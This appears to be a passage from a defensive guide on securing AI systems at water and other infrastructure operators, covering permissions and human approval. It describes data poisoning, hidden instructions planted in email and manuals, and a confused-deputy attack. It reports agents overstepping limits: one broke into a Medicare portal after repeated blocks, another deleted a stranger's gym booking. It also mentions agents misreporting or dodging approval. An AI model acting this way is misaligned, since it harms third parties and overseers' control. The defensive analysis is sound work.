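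The attacker could not use the service to query the historian, open the list of pumps, read the control logic or send a command. With a standing connection, the attacker could have requested every reading the historian held and looked for a way further into the plant.

### Where the model runs

A model can run on the operator's own premises, in a private cloud that reserves equipment for one organisation, or in a public cloud where customers share equipment. Which option is cheapest depends on how much the operator uses the model.

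| Hosting | Exposure | Cost | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On site | Data can stay on the premises, but an intruder in the local network may reach the model | The operator buys equipment and pays staff to maintain it | Can work without the internet, but needs local skills and spare parts |
| Private cloud | If an outside firm runs it, data leaves the site and the firm's staff may have access | Usually a fixed charge for reserved equipment, even when it is idle | Needs the network link and whoever runs the cloud |
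| Public cloud | Data sits on shared equipment, often behind accounts that anyone can try to log in to | Little to pay at first, then charges that grow with use | Needs the link and the provider, which may change or withdraw the model |

Keeping data on site is safer only if someone maintains the equipment. A utility with a single IT employee may leave a server without security updates for months, while a large cloud provider has a team to install them. But outside hosting adds a legal risk, because, as CISA and its partners point out, foreign companies may have to obey their own governments' orders, even against a customer's interests. Storing the data in the customer's own country may not remove that risk if a foreign company runs the data centre.

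Dependence on a cloud model matters most in an emergency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls it essential for critical infrastructure to have plans for operating in isolation for up to three months, and a cloud model could be unavailable for all of that time. The water utility could go back to inspecting its pumps by hand instead of using bearing forecasts, but a plant that used a cloud model to balance electrical loads would need a replacement within seconds.

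Operators can choose hosting separately for each task. A public cloud is a reasonable option for coded pump summaries but a poor one for control logic. A nuclear plant may have good reason to pay for on-site hosting even for a document search tool.

### What to demand from the vendor

An operator needs at least four terms in the contract:

- **No training on operational data.** The vendor may process the data to provide the service but may not train models on it without written permission. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants this to be the default.
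- **Storage location.** The contract names the countries where the vendor keeps the data, the routes it travels and the encryption that protects it. It also sets a date for deletion that covers backups.
- **Notice of faults.** CISA and its partners want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to ordinary security flaws.
- **An off switch.** The operator decides when AI features run, and the equipment keeps working without them.

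The Canadian agency also recommends audit rights and liability terms. An operator can test an off switch on delivery, but it needs audit rights to check whether a vendor is training on its data.

These terms have limits. A court can award damages for a leaked network diagram, but an attacker who has seen it can still use it. Small utilities may also have to accept a vendor's standard contract, which is why NCSC and its partners tell operators to ask how much influence they have over a supplier. If a vendor refuses the terms, the operator can send less data or buy something else.

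The ban on training could also leave vendors with worse models, because a single plant has few serious failures and a vendor could build a better model by pooling records from many plants. NSA and its partners describe a partial solution called federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and shares the results instead of the records. The shared results can still reveal something about the records, so the agencies recommend adding secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. They caution that such methods can take a lot of computing power.

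### Tampering with the data a model learns from

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model makes mistakes. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and if an owner lets an address lapse, anyone can buy it and put different material there. NSA and its partners report that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. An operator cannot check the web data behind a general-purpose model, so the agencies advise asking the developer to certify that the data contains nothing known to be compromised.

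The pump model learns from the utility's own records, so an attacker would have to alter those records. For example, someone with access to the maintenance database could relabel bearing failures as routine replacements, and the model would learn to treat the warning signs as normal.

The agencies recommend keeping a ledger of where each dataset came from and who changed it. Staff can add entries but not alter old ones, and whoever changes a dataset signs the change digitally. The operator also computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and checks it before training. If the data fails the check, staff stop the training and look for the change.

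A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. Readings from a badly calibrated sensor will still pass this check, so engineers also have to compare the data with readings from other instruments and with what repair crews found.

Poisoning can also look like model drift. NSA and its partners give the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but there are exceptions to both. A data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which they list as a cause of drift, would produce an abrupt change, and a patient attacker could alter records slowly. The operator should find the cause before retraining, because retraining on poisoned data would build the tampering into the new model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an approval step before training and a plan for returning to earlier data and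 models.

Attackers can affect some AI systems without tampering with their training data. The Canadian agency describes a July 2025 finding that planted documents could persistently distort the answers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that looks up documents to answer questions. A utility whose staff ask an LLM about repair manuals should therefore control changes to the manuals as strictly as changes to training data.

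### When staff send the data themselves

Controls on the plant's network cannot stop an office employee from pasting a document into a public chatbot. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Politico's sources were unnamed officials, according to The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT*. The files were not classified, but the uploads set off automated alerts. Senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. Accounts published at the time did not give the outcome.

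CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to the agency's block, Coyer reports in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. A spokeswoman called the use "short-term and limited" and said departmental controls were in place. She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, but Lacsina, in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, dates the alerts to August. The accounts do not explain the difference, and none reports that an outsider obtained the files.

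The department already had a safer tool, its own chatbot DHSChat, which keeps data inside federal systems, as Lacsina notes. The exception let a senior official use a public AI service instead, and the sensors seem to have flagged the uploads without stopping them. An organisation that grants such exceptions can limit them by specifying which data is permitted, setting an end date and automatically blocking marked files.

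CISA and its partners had themselves recommended much of the necessary monitoring in December 2025, the month before the Politico report. Operators should log traffic to AI services by device and user, and scan prompts and outputs for sensitive material. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends listing allowed and forbidden tools and searching for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Bans work better when the approved tool is good enough, since people who cannot do their work with it will look for a way around the ban.

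### When too little data makes the model worse

Cutting data can also remove information the model needs. A damaged bearing vibrates at particular frequencies, which an average can hide. Suppose the water utility has records of 20 past bearing failures. A model that receives only average vibration would have caught 11 of them, while one that also receives the eight frequency bands would have caught 17. Adding the network diagram would not have caught any more, so the utility keeps the bands and withholds the diagram. With only 20 failures, a gain of one or two could be luck, so engineers should also have a physical reason to expect that a data field will help.

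People limiting an AI system's data can easily remove useful context by mistake. At the utility whose chlorine estimates went wrong after it changed reservoirs, a label showing which reservoir was in use might have looked unnecessary because it never varied in the training data, but without it staff would have found it much harder to see why the estimates had drifted.

Adding random noise to data has a similar drawback. NSA and its partners describe differential privacy, which uses noise to limit what anyone can learn about individual records, and acknowledge that it can reduce accuracy. In a plant, the noise might hide the small early changes that the model is meant to detect.

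Most predictive models improve with more measurements and better failure records, and often gain little from the material most valuable to an attacker, such as diagrams and control logic. But an LLM that helps engineers understand the control logic is useless without those sensitive documents. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that critical data should ideally have the same protection as the control system and be stored separately from the office network and the internet. An operator who cannot run the LLM under those conditions should not use it.

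### Records for an auditor

An auditor should ask for:

- the list of approved data fields, with the reason for each and the test results that justify the sensitive ones;
- the business case for each connection, the name of its senior owner and the current firewall rules;
- the vendor contract, with evidence of where the data is and whether the vendor has deleted what it should have;
- the origin, change history and hash checks of the data behind the model now in use;
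- logs of what went to AI services and who sent it, including blocked uploads, and a list of people who can read those logs, since they may contain copies of sensitive prompts;
- every exception to a ban on public AI tools, with its approval, limits and end date.

Senator Charles Grassley's (2026) letter to CISA about the ChatGPT uploads is a useful model for handling exceptions. He asked why Gottumukkala had received permission, how his use compared with what was permitted, which documents he had uploaded, what the internal review had found, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files.

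The auditor can then take one file from the staging area and compare its contents with the approved list. In a second test, an employee tries to upload a harmless document with the organisation's "sensitive" marking to a public chatbot. The auditor checks whether the system blocks the upload, whether the log records the attempt and how long the security team takes to respond.

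## Limiting what an AI agent can do

The cloud service that monitors the water utility's 40 pumps can send a warning but cannot act on it. An AI agent in the maintenance office could read the warning, write the work order and buy a new bearing. If it also had an account on the control system, it could slow the pump until the bearing arrived. Each step needs its own permission, and the utility has to decide which to grant.

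### Reading and acting

An agent can disclose information if it has read access and change things if it has permission to act. A utility's agent that can open network diagrams but alter nothing can still copy a diagram into an email or a web search. An agent that can delete files but not open them could erase a year of inspection records. The utility could restore the records from a backup, but it could not undo the disclosure of the diagram.

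The two risks also combine. In guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says AI can open new paths for attack through excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs and automated actions without safeguards. An agent that reads outside email, searches the contract archive and sends messages has all three weaknesses. An attacker can email it a hidden instruction and receive a contract in reply. The utility can block this attack by having one agent read outside email and a separate agent, which never sees that email, search the archive.

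An operator who gives an AI agent a web browser for research also gives it some power to act. To open a page, the agent sends a request to someone else's computer, and a badly built site may let that request change something.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An operator who wants to prevent an agent from deleting logs can write "never delete logs" in its instructions or give it an account without permission to delete them. The instruction is just more text for the model to process. The model will usually follow it, but ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

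If an agent's account lacks permission for an action, separate software refuses the request. The refusal doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so persuasive wording makes no difference. If the agent were instead only instructed not to take the action, and the instruction held 999 times in 1,000, it would still fail about ten times in 10,000 requests, and an attacker could keep rewording a request until the agent complied.

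The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files on company devices. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group tells it to install an update and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If its account had been able to install updates but not change logs, the agent could not have deleted them, whatever the insider wrote.

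Instructions are still useful because some limits are hard to express as permissions, such as not buying parts for a pump that the utility plans to scrap. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, but an operator should not rely on an instruction alone where a single failure would be serious.

### Five groups of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups:

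- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its keys or impersonates it.
- **Design and configuration.** The operator sets the system up badly, for example by adding an outside component without reviewing what it can reach.
- **Behaviour.** The agent misreads a request, pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misreports what it did or follows an attacker's instructions.
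- **Structure.** A fault spreads through connected agents and tools. In one scenario, agents keep replanning and passing one another unclear subtasks until they strain the system's resources.
- **Accountability.** Nobody can work out afterwards which agent, tool or design choice caused the result.

Tighter permissions deal most directly with privilege and configuration. They limit what an agent's bad behaviour can affect, but they do not make the agent behave better.

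### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone uses to do what they may not do themselves. The agencies' example is an agent that handles purchasing approvals and correspondence with vendors:

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluates these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
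2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses in its work.
4. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own privileges, changing contracts and approving payments.
5. No alert sounds, because the logs show a trusted agent doing the kind of work it normally does.

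The attacker doesn't have to break into the financial system, because that system checks only that the purchasing agent is allowed to approve payments, not who is behind the request. A safer system would check the permissions of both the agent and the person behind the request, and allow only what both are permitted to do. If a warehouse clerk can request a payment but not approve it, an agent working for the clerk should not be able to approve it either.

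This is harder when an agent runs on a schedule and no person made the request. The agent's own permissions are then the main limit, so they should be narrower. Here the organisation could have let the agent prepare payments but required approval from a different account. The attacker could still have queued a false payment, but someone would have had a chance to reject it.

The scenario is invented, and the agencies do not estimate how often such attacks happen. The scenario involves several of the five groups. The excess access is a privilege risk, the single permission check is a configuration fault, and logs that look normal make it harder to tell who was responsible.

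### Eight controls, in order of setting up

The operator first gives each agent **its own identity** and keys instead of letting it use an employee's account. Staff can then tell from the logs which agent acted, and can shut one agent out without stopping the others. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing to connect any that aren't on it. Someone has to keep the register up to date. Older plant equipment may support only one shared password, so the operator needs to put a guarded intermediary between that equipment and the agents, or should keep agents away from it.

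The identity then receives **minimum permissions**. The agencies give two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Narrow permissions limit what a mistake or a takeover can affect, but they also cause delays, because the agent will sometimes stop when it lacks a permission nobody foresaw. Staff may grant broad access to end these interruptions, which is how the purchasing agent got its privileges. Starting with almost no permissions and adding each one when a task needs it is slower but safer.

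**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a stolen key works. If an agent needs the purchasing system for ten minutes a day but holds a permanent key, a thief can use that key at any time. If the system instead issues a credential for each job and cancels it afterwards, a stolen credential stops working when the job ends. The operator has to run a service that issues these credentials, and the agent stops working if the service fails. An attacker who controls the agent during a job can still use that job's credential.

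**A list of allowed tools** keeps the agent from using whatever software it finds. Attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and the agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The list should name approved versions as well as tools. Staff then have to check each update before allowing it, which can delay a security fix. The list offers little protection if it includes a tool that can do almost anything, such as a command line.

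The next control is **a check at every request**. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets gets its authorisation only when it starts. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old authorisation and can call functions for managing customer accounts. Checking each call could have blocked them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* extends this rule, part of an approach called zero trust, to AI agents, so that the system verifies trust again whenever an agent asks for a new resource. The checks may add little delay. At a twentieth of a second each, 2,000 checks a day would take 100 seconds. Writing and maintaining the rules takes far more effort, and a rule that is too loose will approve a harmful request every time.

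**Isolation** keeps a fault or an intruder in one agent from spreading to others. In the support scenario, the attacker reaches the billing and refund agents because the organisation has not separated them properly. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest distinct roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions, with strict controls on what passes between them. This separation adds components to maintain, and it slows work because agents can no longer share all their information.

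**Logs that the agent cannot alter** let investigators reconstruct what happened. The agent's software can add entries to the log but cannot edit or remove them, and a person must approve any request to delete logs. The tools and the systems they affect should keep records too, because an agent's description of its actions may be wrong. Entries should name both whoever made the request and the agent that acted, since the purchasing agent's log looked normal without that detail. Logs take storage and staff time, and they help prevent problems only if someone acts on them.

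Lastly, the agent must be **unable to change its own permissions**. Otherwise it could remove every other limit, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. This includes indirect changes, such as editing a script that runs with an administrator's rights or creating a second agent with wider access. The agencies allow an agent to pass on authority only with approval or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. An administrator therefore has to handle each increase in the agent's permissions, so an increase needed overnight may have to wait until morning.

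The agencies recommend systems that automatically cut an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm could interrupt useful work, so staff need another way to do the job until the permissions are restored.

A small utility may not have the staff for all eight. It could simplify the setup by giving a single agent read access to one copied dataset and no power to act. It would still need a separate account and a log, but not a service for issuing purchasing credentials.

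### A maintenance agent's permissions

A set point is the target a controller tries to maintain, such as the pressure in a pipe. The water utility could set up its maintenance agent as follows.

| Action | Permission | How the utility enforces it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read sensor summaries | Allowed | The agent's account can open a copy of the approved summaries and nothing else | The agent misreads the data or discloses when pumps run |
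| Draft a work order | Allowed | The account can create drafts but cannot issue, close or delete orders | The draft names the wrong pump, or the agent never writes one |
| Order parts | Allowed after approval | The purchasing system holds the order until a buyer approves it, then issues a credential for that order only | The buyer approves the wrong part |
| Change a set point | Technically impossible | The agent has no account on the control system, no tool for sending commands and no network route to the controllers | An engineer makes a harmful change on the agent's advice |

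The utility lets the agent draft work orders because a planner reviews them before a crew acts. It does not let the agent close or postpone existing work orders, since a missed inspection could leave a failing pump in service. The purchasing system, rather than the agent, determines when a purchase needs approval, because a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue could cause the agent to classify a purchase as routine.

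The three barriers in the last row back one another up. If a technician opens a network route to the controllers by mistake, the agent still has no account or tool to use there. However, a software flaw or a later change to the system could make a "technically impossible" action possible. When engineers use test equipment to check what the agent's account can do, they should therefore also try to delete a log entry and add a permission. They should repeat the test after every change to the agent, its tools or the network.

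Such tight limits can remove the reason for using an agent. If the utility can list every action in advance and the inputs have a fixed format, as the pump summaries do, an ordinary program might do the work more cheaply and predictably. It could probably turn the pump warnings into draft orders. An agent is more useful when the work also involves interpreting technicians' notes, old manuals and suppliers' emails, which it can do with only a few permitted actions. Work that needs an unpredictable range of actions fits these limits poorly, and the operator should be reluctant to give it to an agent at all.

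### The Medicare and booking incidents

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

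An Australian government health portal blocked an OpenAI agent several times before the agent found a way in, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The agent then opened non-public files and wrote data to the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government published a review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's account with the review's.

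The task seems to have needed only published information, yet the agent could send requests to a live government server. A tool that could only fetch published pages, or search a stored copy of them, would have restricted it more, though the agent might have found fewer useful sources. The portal's refusals protected its files only until the agent found a flaw. Withholding a permission limits an agent more strongly than an instruction does, but only if the software that enforces the limit works.

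On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an ABC News report about an ordinary user's AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and could not undo the removal. The directorate gave the case as an example of an agent reaching its goal by an unintended shortcut.

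According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the user, an Australian named Andrew who works in the AI industry, had asked whether he could move up the list. The gym's website displayed limits that the underlying system did not enforce, so they were in effect instructions without matching permissions. Nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who held the booking.

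Accounts differ on the result. IBTimes UK reports that the agent gave Andrew first place, while the agent's message in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) says he moved from fourth to third. The public account depends heavily on Andrew and the agent's messages, and the developer of the booking software had not responded to a request for comment, so the account is better evidence of the kind of failure than of its details.

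Engadget asks whether Andrew should have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Nobody can list every bad shortcut in advance. A tool that could only book one class in Andrew's name, within the published dates, would have made such a list unnecessary. The gym could have protected its other members by checking who was entitled to cancel each booking, whatever software Andrew used.

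### An operator's own agent and someone else's

Andrew's own agent did more than he asked, and an outsider's agent changed the gym's records. Infrastructure operators face both problems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* distinguishes between the risk of malicious actors using AI and the risk of an organisation's own use of it, and says one named executive should be accountable for both.

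An operator can restrict its own agent, read its logs and switch it off, but it can't do any of this to someone else's agent and may not know that the agent exists. The operator's own systems therefore have to check every request, regardless of who or what sent it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises organisations to look for unusual behaviour instead of only matching activity against known attacks. That may help against agents that try new combinations of steps, but operators first have to learn what normal traffic looks like.

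In the Medicare case, the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. It used an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours, Information Age reports. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail.

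OpenAI apparently had records of the agent's activity long before anyone there recognised the intrusion. Reliable logs would not have shortened that delay unless a person or software was looking for agents that went beyond their tasks. An operator that could be the target of such an intrusion can at least make sure staff check its security inbox every day and know whom to tell.

An outsider can also take over an operator's agent, as in the purchasing scenario. Staff may mistake this for a software fault. If they only restart the agent, the attacker still controls the compromised tool and can send new requests. They need to cancel the agent's credentials, disconnect its tools and check what it did before they let it work again.

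### What permissions cannot prevent

An agent can do harm even if it has only the access its task requires. The maintenance agent needs to read sensor summaries and write drafts, so it can still misread a summary, write a bad draft or fail to write one. Limiting its permissions can't prevent omissions, but a simple program can compare the week's warnings with the agent's work orders and list any warning that has no work order.

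Permitted actions can also add up to harm. If the utility later lets the agent buy parts costing less than $1,000 without approval, the agent could place 60 orders of $900 in one night, each within the limit, and spend $54,000. A daily spending limit would catch this, but one low enough to stop every harmful purchase would also block a genuine emergency order. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend limits on how fast agents work and how much computing capacity they use.

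The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider who misuses legitimate access while appearing to work normally. For example, an agent allowed to email suppliers could leak details of the utility's pumps in an order. The utility can reduce this risk by replacing free text with a form for part numbers and quantities. It cannot do the same for work orders, because repair crews need explanations.

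Those explanations let the agent affect equipment that it cannot control directly. A supplier's manual might contain a hidden instruction to lower a pressure set point, and the agent might copy it into a work order as a step before the repair. The technician has permission to make that change and may assume that an engineer has checked the figure. The technician would then be the confused deputy, and the change would go ahead unless someone compared the figure with the pump's usual settings.

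## Deciding when a person must approve

The water utility's maintenance agent needs a buyer's approval to order parts but can draft a work order on its own. Someone who has to approve hundreds of routine steps a day has little time for the few that matter, so the utility has to choose which actions need a person's approval and make sure that person can judge them.

### Before, during or after

People can control an AI system by approving its actions before they take effect, by watching it work and interrupting it, or by reviewing completed actions and correcting mistakes. ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to build all three into an agent's workflow.

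Approval works only if the process can wait for an answer. If the AI system acts under supervision instead, someone must be able to notice a problem and stop it before the harm is done. An operator can check whether this is possible by adding up how long each step takes. Suppose an AI system opens a storage tank's inlet too far and the tank will overflow in 20 minutes. If staff need 6 minutes to notice, 4 to confirm the problem and 2 to close the valve, they finish with 8 minutes to spare. If the tank would overflow in 10 minutes, even attentive staff would be too late, and the utility would need prior approval or an automatic cut-off.

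The UK's NCSC warns that AI agents are harder to supervise because they can act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Interrupting an agent can also do harm. If it switches off one pump before starting the replacement, an operator who stops it between the two steps leaves the pipe with no pump running. Engineers should arrange the steps so that a person can safely stop the system after any of them.

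Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards takes the least staff time and suits small mistakes that are easy to undo. It offers little protection against serious harm, because a monthly review may find an error a month late. Review is most informative when it covers actions that a person refused or a guardrail blocked, because these show what the agent would have done without the control. ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to review those actions first.

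### Sorting actions

The same agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve high-impact actions and those where an error would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They do not provide a scoring formula. A utility deciding what an agent may do could sort some actions like this:

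| Action | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo it? | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a pump's name in a maintenance file | Slight | Low | Yes, from the earlier version | Review a sample each month |
| Move a greasing job by two days | Slight | Moderate | Yes, if a planner sees it in time | Planner watches the schedule and can reverse changes |
| Delete old alarm records | Investigators may lose evidence | Low | Only while a backup exists | Approval |
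| Postpone a safety valve inspection | The valve may fail when needed | Moderate | Only before the valve is needed | Approval by a safety engineer |
| Release water from a dam | People downstream may drown | Unknown | No | No access for the agent |

An operator can multiply an error's impact by its likelihood to get an expected loss. An action that goes wrong once in 10 times and costs $200 when it does has an expected loss of $20. One that goes wrong once in 10,000 times and costs $2 million has an expected loss of $200, so it deserves more attention even though it almost always goes well. But the likelihood is usually the least certain figure, especially for agents, because tests cover only part of their real use. If the second action really goes wrong once in 1,000 times, its expected loss is $2,000. A low estimate of error is therefore a poor reason to remove a check from a severe, irreversible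 action, though a high estimate is a good reason to add one.

Reversibility also depends on who bears the harm. A utility can restore water pressure minutes after cutting it by mistake, but that doesn't help a hospital that lost water during an operation.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly wants people to approve an agent's work at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its framework for AI agents dates from 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law. The law firm CMS adds, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Complexity is a weaker guide than impact, since a simple command to open a valve can do more harm than a complex task like summarising 400 inspection reports.

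ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. For high stakes, they want a person's approval as well. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they share a model or read the same false data, and the agencies also warn that one compromised agent can exploit a consensus mechanism. A second agent is more useful for rejecting bad proposals before they reach a person. The person should still check the proposals it approves as carefully as they would without it.

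### Why the AI should not choose

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, and must not delegate that choice to the agent. One reason is that the same misunderstanding can lead an agent both to choose a bad action and to classify it as not needing approval. An agent that mistakes a safety valve for an ordinary one may propose to postpone its inspection and treat the change as routine, so no one would be asked to approve it. An attacker's hidden instruction could have the same effect. An agent that has to finish a job quickly may also classify actions as routine to avoid waiting for approval.

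The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which relies partly on the agent's judgement. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by letting the agent request more approvals than the rules require but never fewer. Software outside the agent holds the list of actions that need approval and blocks each one until a person agrees. The software should also block any action that is not on any list.

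The rules need a limit on the total change an agent can make in a day without approval, as with the agent's small purchases. Otherwise, if the rules required approval only for pressure changes above 5 per cent, an agent could make six changes of 4 per cent without asking anyone.

### What the approver needs

Suppose an AI tool detects vibration in pump 14 and proposes slowing it from 1,450 to 1,200 revolutions per minute. The utility first needs to name the person who decides, such as the shift supervisor, and a deputy. Whoever decides must know the equipment and have authority to refuse without a production manager's permission. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but holding the supervisor responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to judge the proposal.

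Making an outside contractor the only approver is risky, particularly for cyber defence. Preferred incident-response firms may be unavailable during a surge of attacks, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

The supervisor then needs to see the exact command, the readings behind it and when the sensors took them, the expected effect, and how to undo the change. The control system rather than the agent should display the command, because an agent can misreport what it is doing. Approval should cover only that command and expire after a short time, perhaps 15 minutes. If the agent later changes 1,200 to 900, it needs new approval.

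A graph from the same vibration sensor would repeat any fault in that sensor, so the supervisor also needs an independent reading. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, including their own senses, temperature sensors and voltage readings. A technician could check the pump with a handheld vibration meter. If the meter shows nothing unusual, the supervisor has a specific reason to refuse.

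The time each check takes limits how many requests one person can handle. Forty requests in an eight-hour shift, at three minutes each, take two hours. Three hundred would leave 96 seconds for each, even if the supervisor did nothing else. The utility should then reduce the number of requests, either by giving the AI less to do or by having a person review minor actions afterwards.

Finally, the utility has to decide what happens if nobody answers, and it should never treat silence as approval. After 10 minutes, for example, the request could go to the deputy while pump 14 stays at its current speed. Keeping the same speed is not always safe, so a conventional temperature switch should still stop the pump if the bearing overheats. If software in an emergency call centre proposes lowering a call's priority and no one responds, the call should keep its higher priority.

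IMDA wants regular audits of human oversight, partly because automation bias is a bigger concern with more capable agents. An auditor can start with the approval log. A supervisor who approved 200 requests in a row, at four seconds each, probably did not take any independent readings. The auditor can also leave a harmless request unanswered on test equipment to see whether the default response to unanswered requests works.

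### Systems that recommend and systems that act

CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. They advise operators to put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management. An engineer who receives the AI's proposal to replace a bearing would then assess, schedule and record it as they would a colleague's. The plant doesn't need a separate approval process, and the usual safety checks still apply.

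For active systems that update the control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where people can intervene, and they name three ways to trigger them:

- **Safety thresholds.** The AI has to stop and wait for a person when pressure reaches a set value, even if it predicts that the pressure will fall again.
- **Alternative sensors.** If a separate gauge disagrees with the one that the AI uses, an operator decides which to trust before the AI continues.
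- **State changes.** The AI needs permission to move the plant from one condition to another, such as from start-up to normal running.

A passive system can become an active one without any change to its permissions. If engineers accept every recommendation automatically, the system controls the maintenance schedule in practice.

Requiring a person's approval also doesn't help when the AI fails to give a warning, whether the system is passive or active, so the utility has to continue its routine inspections.

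### How many alarms are real

How well a person can judge proposals also depends on how many are wrong. As with the 10,000 pump readings, false alarms can far outnumber true ones when faults are rare.

A larger utility might use an AI system to check 200 pumps every day. If each pump develops a fault once every 1,000 days on average, the utility has 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 faults a day. The system detects 95 per cent of them, which gives 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 true alarms a day, or about one every five days. It also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the 199.8 pumps that are healthy on an average day, which gives about 4.0 false alarms a day. About 4.5 per cent of all alarms are therefore real (0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 4.0)).

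If engineers could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent without missing more faults, false alarms would fall to 0.4 a day and about 32 per cent of alarms would be real. The table assumes a technician spends 30 minutes on each alarm.

| | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.2% false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alarms per day | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| False alarms per day | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 32% |
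| Alarms per year | about 1,530 | about 215 |
| Staff time per year | about 760 hours | about 110 hours |
| Staff time per fault found | 11 hours | 1.6 hours |

Even the worse system may be worth having, because technicians who follow its alarms would find one fault per 11 hours of work. If they checked pumps at random, they would find one per 1,000 checks, or 500 hours of work. But letting the system stop a pump automatically at each alarm would be a poor choice, because it would stop about four healthy pumps a day and be wrong 21 times out of 22.

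The table leaves out how false alarms affect attention. A technician who has found nothing wrong 20 times in a row may rush the next check and miss a real fault.

Engineers often reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, which also makes it miss more faults. Suppose the lower false-alarm rate cuts detection from 95 to 70 per cent. The utility has 73 faults a year, so it would miss about 22 instead of 4. It would save about 670 hours of staff time, or roughly 36 hours for each extra missed fault. The change is not worthwhile if the harm from a missed fault usually outweighs a week of staff time.

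A second, independent test can do better. Suppose a separate temperature sensor confirms 95 per cent of the real faults but only 10 per cent of the false alarms. About 31 per cent of the remaining alarms are then real, and the utility still catches 90 per cent of all faults. The gain depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. If hot weather causes false readings in both, the second test will confirm many of the false alarms.

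### When a person is too slow

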